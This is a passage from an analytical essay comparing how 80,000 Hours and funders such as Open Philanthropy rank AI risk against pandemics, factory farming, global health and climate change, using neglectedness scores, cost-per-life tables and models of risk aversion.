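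Forum users found this hard to check. One said that all six external advisers named on the website had close links to effective altruism and longtermism. Arden replied that the charity consulted many others, and that people who shared its values were keener to help. A university teacher was reluctant to send students to 80,000 Hours unless they were longtermists. Others asked for a new scoring system based on whatever factors actually drove the ranking.

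Arden was right that a score of 26 looks more exact than it is. But a published score lets outsiders see which input to dispute and how changing it would affect the total. When spending on AI safety rises tenfold, AI's score has to fall by two points unless somebody argues that the work has become more useful in other ways. If the list had no scores, AI could stay first without anyone making that argument.

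Arden responded to one criticism, Thorstad's work on the value of reducing existential risk, which the staff had discussed. Arden personally thought Thorstad's arguments made an astronomical value unlikely, but that reducing the risk could still be very valuable. Arden therefore agreed that nobody should treat "does this reduce existential risk?" as a substitute for every other question about a cause.

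### The turn to AGI

In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved factory farming into the top group of its problem rankings, roughly level with nuclear weapons, and moved climate change out of that group to a place next to global health (*Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, 2024).

A big part of the reason was that annual climate finance had nearly doubled, from about $640 billion to $1.265 trillion, over 3,000 times the $410 million spent on factory farming. Projected warming by 2100 under existing policies had also fallen, from about 3.9°C in 2014 to about 2.7°C ten years later. The charity still expected climate change to kill millions of people, but thought it much less likely to cause extinction than AI or engineered pandemics. It kept factory farming below AI because it thought the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe this century might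 be several percent, or even more than 10%.

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on helping the world through the arrival of AGI. In June, its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list and merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict. It also removed "meta" problems, because staff had always found it hard to rank them against the problems they were meant to help solve. These included building effective altruism and research into priorities, two of the three causes the charity had recommended in 2016.

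Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted the list in January 2026:

1. AI systems that seek power
2. Small groups using AI to concentrate power
3. Engineered pandemics
4. Emerging challenges
5. War or rivalry between great powers
6. Factory farming
7. The suffering of wild animals
8. Global health
9. Climate change

AI dominates the list more than it first appears to, because the fourth entry is a group of less-studied problems, and most of these, such as the moral status of digital minds, also come from AI. But 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* calls the top three "nearly tied", so the list gives someone with a talent for biology little reason to switch from working on pandemics to working on AI.

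Part of the change comes from how 80,000 Hours divides up the subject. In 2016, "risks from artificial intelligence" was one entry, mostly about systems with the wrong goals. Power grabs now have their own entry, and only a few dozen people work on them, so they look far more neglected than AI risk as a whole. The charity thinks they may deserve a newcomer's time even more than the danger of AI taking over. It also admits that they might not add much to the problem if people dealt with the other risks.

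Definitions matter as much for pandemics. According to the 2024 update, climate finance was about ten times global funding for biosecurity, which would put biosecurity funding well over $100 billion. The charity's current list gives engineered pandemics $1–2 billion a year. The larger figure presumably includes a lot of ordinary disease control, and the difference changes the score by about four points. Pandemics are about as neglected as AI safety if the smaller figure is used, which fits a near tie, but they would fall well behind with the larger one.

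### What funders did

In 2015, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy sorted global catastrophic risks into five levels of priority. They put only biosecurity in the first level and AI in the second, along with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids. Nuclear weapons were in the third, climate change in the fourth and asteroids in the fifth.

They rated the overall risk from AI as high, the same as for biosecurity, but ranked AI second because they were unsure what a donor could usefully do. They saw relatively strong opportunities in biosecurity, while Musk had just given AI safety $10 million. GiveWell put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each, so his gift was about five times their combined annual budgets. By 2016 Karnofsky was more confident that a donor could help, and he made AI a major priority.

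He kept some of the money in causes other than AI. Later in 2016 he set out a policy he called worldview diversification. A worldview is a set of beliefs about what matters and what counts as good evidence, including whether future people count as much as living ones. The funder gives substantial sums to the best work under each worldview it finds plausible, instead of giving everything to the cause with the highest expected value.

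An invented example shows why that might be sensible. Suppose a donor thinks two worldviews are equally likely. Under the first, a dollar spent on AI safety does 1,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on malaria. Under the second, it does a tenth as much. If the donor counts a dollar for malaria as one unit of good under both worldviews, a dollar for AI scores 1,000 or 0.1, which averages about 500, so all the money should go to AI. But if a dollar for AI is the unit, a dollar for malaria scores 0.001 or 10, which averages about 5, so all the money should go to malaria.

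Those two calculations use the same facts about the world. There is no agreed way to convert good under one worldview into good under the other, so an average over both depends on an arbitrary choice. Splitting the money avoids that choice, but if the first worldview is right, half the budget does a thousandth of the good it could have done.

Coefficient Giving still spreads its money across causes. In 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion to AI, and it also committed $1 billion to GiveWell. The GiveWell commitment would be hard to explain if its staff all believed that AI work did 100 times as much good per dollar and cared about nothing else. The Survival and Flourishing Fund concentrates its money much more heavily on AI. Of the roughly $34 million it allocated in 2025, about $29 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity.

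A donor can give half to each cause, but splitting is less useful to someone choosing a job because, as 80,000 Hours points out, each person has only one career.

### Dollars per life saved

Cost per life offers a way to compare AI with global health without putting any value on future generations. If AI would otherwise kill everyone, the expected number of lives saved by doubling a year's spending on safety is

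8 billion × risk of catastrophe × share of the risk removed

Dividing the cost of the doubling by the expected number of lives saved gives the cost per life. With Wiblin's figures for 2017, the doubling costs $10 million and saves an expected 2.56 million lives, or about $4 per life.

| Annual spending | Risk | Share removed by a doubling | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, as in 2017 | 3.2% | 1% | $4 |
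| $1 billion | 3.2% | 1% | $400 |
| $1 billion | 0.38%, the superforecasters' median | 1% | $3,300 |
| $1 billion | 0.38% | 0.1% | $33,000 |

80,000 Hours reports that GiveWell has found charities able to save a child's life for about $3,000. On Wiblin's numbers, AI safety was about 750 times as cost-effective as those charities in 2017. With spending at $1 billion a year, it is still about eight times as cost-effective if his other numbers hold. On the superforecasters' estimate of the risk, it is slightly less cost-effective than the charities, and if doubling spending also removes only 0.1% of the risk, it is one-eleventh as cost-effective. If each doubling removes 1%, AI safety matches the charities when the risk is about 0.4%.

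The table favours AI in two ways. First, it assumes that one year of doubled spending achieves the whole reduction in risk. If spending had to stay doubled for ten years, every figure would be ten times higher, and even the second row would show a higher cost per life than the health charities. Second, it assumes that the catastrophe kills everybody, whereas Wiblin's 3.2% covered any "serious catastrophe". If only one in ten of those would end in extinction, and the rest killed comparatively few people, the cost would again rise about tenfold. The table also favours the health charities in one way, because GiveWell's $3,000 is the cost per life for its better opportunities today, and a further billion dollars would probably save fewer lives per dollar.

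80,000 Hours makes a much bolder claim than the one in the second row. It thinks work on AI is "plausibly another 100 times" as effective as the best work in global health, which would mean saving a life for $30. If we count only living people and assume spending of $1 billion a year, a factor of 100 would require a risk of about 10%, with each doubling of spending removing 4% of that risk. Someone who thinks those numbers are too high can reach a factor of 100 only by counting future generations or by working on a part of the field where almost no one works yet.

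The two kinds of figure rest on very different evidence. Researchers have tested health treatments in randomised trials, where chance decides who receives the treatment, and charities can count the nets and vaccines they deliver. People still make mistakes in the calculations. A table of treatments that helped inspire 80,000 Hours ranked childhood vaccination among the best and exaggerated the benefit of its top entry. The best treatments stayed on top after researchers corrected the mistakes.

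Nobody can run a trial on extinction, and nobody has observed the 1% that a doubling is supposed to remove. The health figure might be off by a factor of two, but the AI figure could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. 80,000 Hours advises starting by assuming that an intervention isn't very effective, and moving away from that assumption only as far as the evidence allows. By that advice, a reader should trust a $400 estimate based on guesses less than a $3,000 estimate based on trials, though even a little trust in a very favorable estimate can be enough to justify the work.

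### Two kinds of caution

Some people would rather be fairly sure of doing some good than take a small chance of doing an enormous amount. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a model for comparing causes that accounts for this risk aversion. Whether caution counts against AI, as many people expect, depends on what a person is cautious about.

Suppose a donor has $1 billion and accepts the second row of the table. Giving it all to health charities would almost certainly save about 333,000 lives, if the cost stayed at $3,000 per life. Giving it to AI safety would have about one chance in 3,100 of saving 8 billion people, which is 2.56 million lives on average. A donor who maximises expected value would choose AI safety.

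One way to model caution is to weight a good outcome by the square of its probability, so that unlikely outcomes count for much less. If the donor applies this rule to the difference the gift makes, the AI option is worth only about 800 lives, because the square of one in 3,100 is about one in ten million. The health charities are nearly certain to succeed, so their value hardly changes, and it is 400 times that of the AI option.

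The donor could instead apply the same rule to how the world turns out, which gives extra weight to avoiding the worst result. The gift to AI safety raises the chance that humanity survives from 96.8% to 96.832%. The square of that chance rises by about 0.062 percentage points, which is worth nearly 5 million lives. This kind of caution makes giving to AI safety about 16 times as good as giving to health, instead of about eight times.

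Few people say which kind of risk they want to avoid. Two people who agree about every probability should still lean towards different causes if one fears having wasted a career, which favours malaria, and the other fears the end of the world, which favours AI.

### The case for health and for animals

Advocates of global health begin with the gap between rich and poor countries. Britain's health service and several American agencies will spend over $1 million to save a life. 80,000 Hours puts the cost at $3,000 for a good malaria charity, and says a year working at one might do as much for health as 300 years in a typical healthcare job in a rich country. The field also has a record of success. Annual deaths from diarrhoea fell by about 3 million over five decades, partly thanks to a cheap solution of sugar and salts. That is more than the average of 2 million people a year killed by wars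 and political famines in the 20th century.

AI safety has no comparable record. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, Sadoff made this a moral objection. Sadoff answered Wiblin's comparison with fire insurance by writing that tuberculosis kills three people every minute, and that money spent on an unimaginable catastrophe certainly lets some of them die.

The complaint is correct in principle, since every dollar could be spent on something else, but its weight depends on the amount. Tuberculosis kills about 1.6 million people a year. The $9 million that the AI safety field spent in 2017 could have saved about 3,000 people through GiveWell's charities. At the same rate, $1 billion a year could save over 300,000, so the cost to be justified is now a hundred times greater than when the piece Sadoff criticizes was written.

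The philosopher Peter Singer argued that animals suffer on a far larger scale than people do. 80,000 Hours counts about 75 billion chickens and 100 billion farmed fish killed each year, along with 255–605 billion shrimp, crabs and other crustaceans. Advocates can make progress even if people keep eating meat. One set of campaigns cost about $85 million over ten years and persuaded hundreds of companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Eggs became 1–3 cents more expensive, and the campaigns have spared about a billion hens from cages.

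If the companies would not have changed otherwise, that is about 12 hens per dollar, so the $3,000 that saves a child could keep 35,000 hens out of cages. Anyone who values sparing one hen from a cage at more than 1/35,000 of a child's life should prefer the hen campaigns, at least while campaigns this successful are still available. If AI safety saves a life for $400, as in the second row of the table, the threshold would be about 1/4,700.

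80,000 Hours accepts that animals may matter much less than people, but cites Rethink Priorities, which found it hard to justify extremely low estimates of animals' capacity to suffer. The threshold for hens is already very low, so people who reject the campaigns usually need to believe that hens hardly count at all, or that the future matters far more than hens or children now alive.

### Nuclear war first

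People who care about existential risk also disagree about how to rank the risks. In *Best problems to work on?*, Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, responded to 80,000 Hours' scored list by putting nuclear war first, biotechnology second and AI third. He ranked nuclear war highest because it could happen at any moment with weapons that already existed. He thought people still had some time to find safeguards for biotechnology before it became too widespread to control.

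Sandberg added that AI might come first for specialist groups like his own institute, which could do something about the neglect of AI while working out how much priority it deserved. Such a ranking is based on what a small research group can add, rather than on where most of the world's effort should go. 80,000 Hours also ranks causes this way, and says its list would have to be completely different if everyone followed it.

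He also placed two problems missing from the charity's current list alongside existential risk. One was how societies gather information and make decisions, which he thought was getting worse in some respects. Fixing it would help with nearly everything else. The other was ageing, which he said kills 100,000 people a day, or over 36 million a year. Spread over the years to 2100, the forecasting tournament's estimates for AI came to between 400,000 and 3 million expected deaths a year. By that count, ageing is at least 12 times as big a problem.

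80,000 Hours agrees that ageing is an enormous problem, and attributes almost two thirds of the world's ill health to it. But many scientists think ageing is very hard to slow, and ordinary medical research already does much of the basic work needed. The charity's objection is therefore about solvability, which is an awkward reason to prefer AI because the case for solvability there also rests on personal judgment.

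### Which beliefs change the order

80,000 Hours says it ranks AI first mainly because it thinks that AGI may arrive very soon and transform the world, that people should concentrate on existential risks, and that future generations matter. It is also willing to back work that may achieve nothing. It describes how its list would change if some of these beliefs were wrong.

| Beliefs | What would probably come out on top |
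|---|---|
| All four | AI, with engineered pandemics close behind |
| None of the four, but animals count | AI stands out less, and factory farming and global health rise |
| None of the four, and animals do not count | Possibly global health |
| Only people alive now count, but AGI could transform the world by 2030 | Plausibly still AI and pandemics |

The last row matters most for the many people who care about AI but are not longtermists, and the cost-per-life figures only partly support it. Even if doubling spending for a year achieved the whole reduction, AI work would cost more per life saved than GiveWell's charities if the risk is below about 0.4%. The concerned forecasters put the risk at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, so the two groups should rank the causes differently even if they agree about whom to count.

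A forum user who replied to Arden suggested publishing a separate list for each goal. The user guessed that farmed animals would lead the list for increasing welfare over the next few decades, biosecurity the list for preventing global catastrophes in the same period, and AI the list for preventing extinction this century. They also guessed that global health would do well on a list for economic growth. Readers could then choose their values and look up the matching ranking, but those who hold several of these goals would still have to decide how to trade them off.

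For an individual, personal fit may matter more than all these differences. It could cancel even the factor of 100 by which 80,000 Hours thinks AI beats global health.

### Whether the comparison is still current

Since shifting its focus to AGI, 80,000 Hours has warned that its views on other problems are unlikely to stay up to date, because they rest mainly on past research. It calls the new strategy a "significant bet" and says factory farming or global health might be more promising if AI stops improving or proves less dangerous than it fears.

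The charity has a reasonable defence. It ranked AI first for nine years before it specialised, so the ranking led to the strategy. AI also changes much faster than malaria, so it makes sense for a small team to study AI more often. And if AGI arrives within a few years, it will affect every other cause, for example by producing cheap substitutes for meat, so someone who works on farm animals has reason to follow AI too.

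A ranking of two causes goes out of date when either changes. If rich countries cut their health aid, the next dollar for malaria would do more good, and a charity that had stopped comparing causes might not notice. 80,000 Hours has also built its staff, advice and reputation around one cause. Its researchers may be as honest as before, but they have less reason to look for evidence that they chose the wrong one.

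Adjusting for changes in spending gives a rough update to the old scores. AI scored 26 in about 2019, assuming spending of around $100 million a year. At $1 billion, it falls two points to 24. Factory farming scored 23, with spending of $10–100 million. The newer figure of $410 million lowers that by about two points, to around 21. Global health stays at 21 if spending on it has not changed much.

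AI would still lead by about three points, but the charity used to regard a gap of that size as close to a tie. The update doesn't change the scores for scale and solvability, which may both have risen for AI because progress has sped up in recent years and researchers can now run experiments they couldn't before. 80,000 Hours may well have judged that they had risen when it kept AI first, but without scores, outsiders can't tell how much of AI's lead now depends on that judgment. Readers who want a second opinion can turn to Probably Good, a careers organisation that 80,000 Hours recommends to people interested in a wider set of problems.
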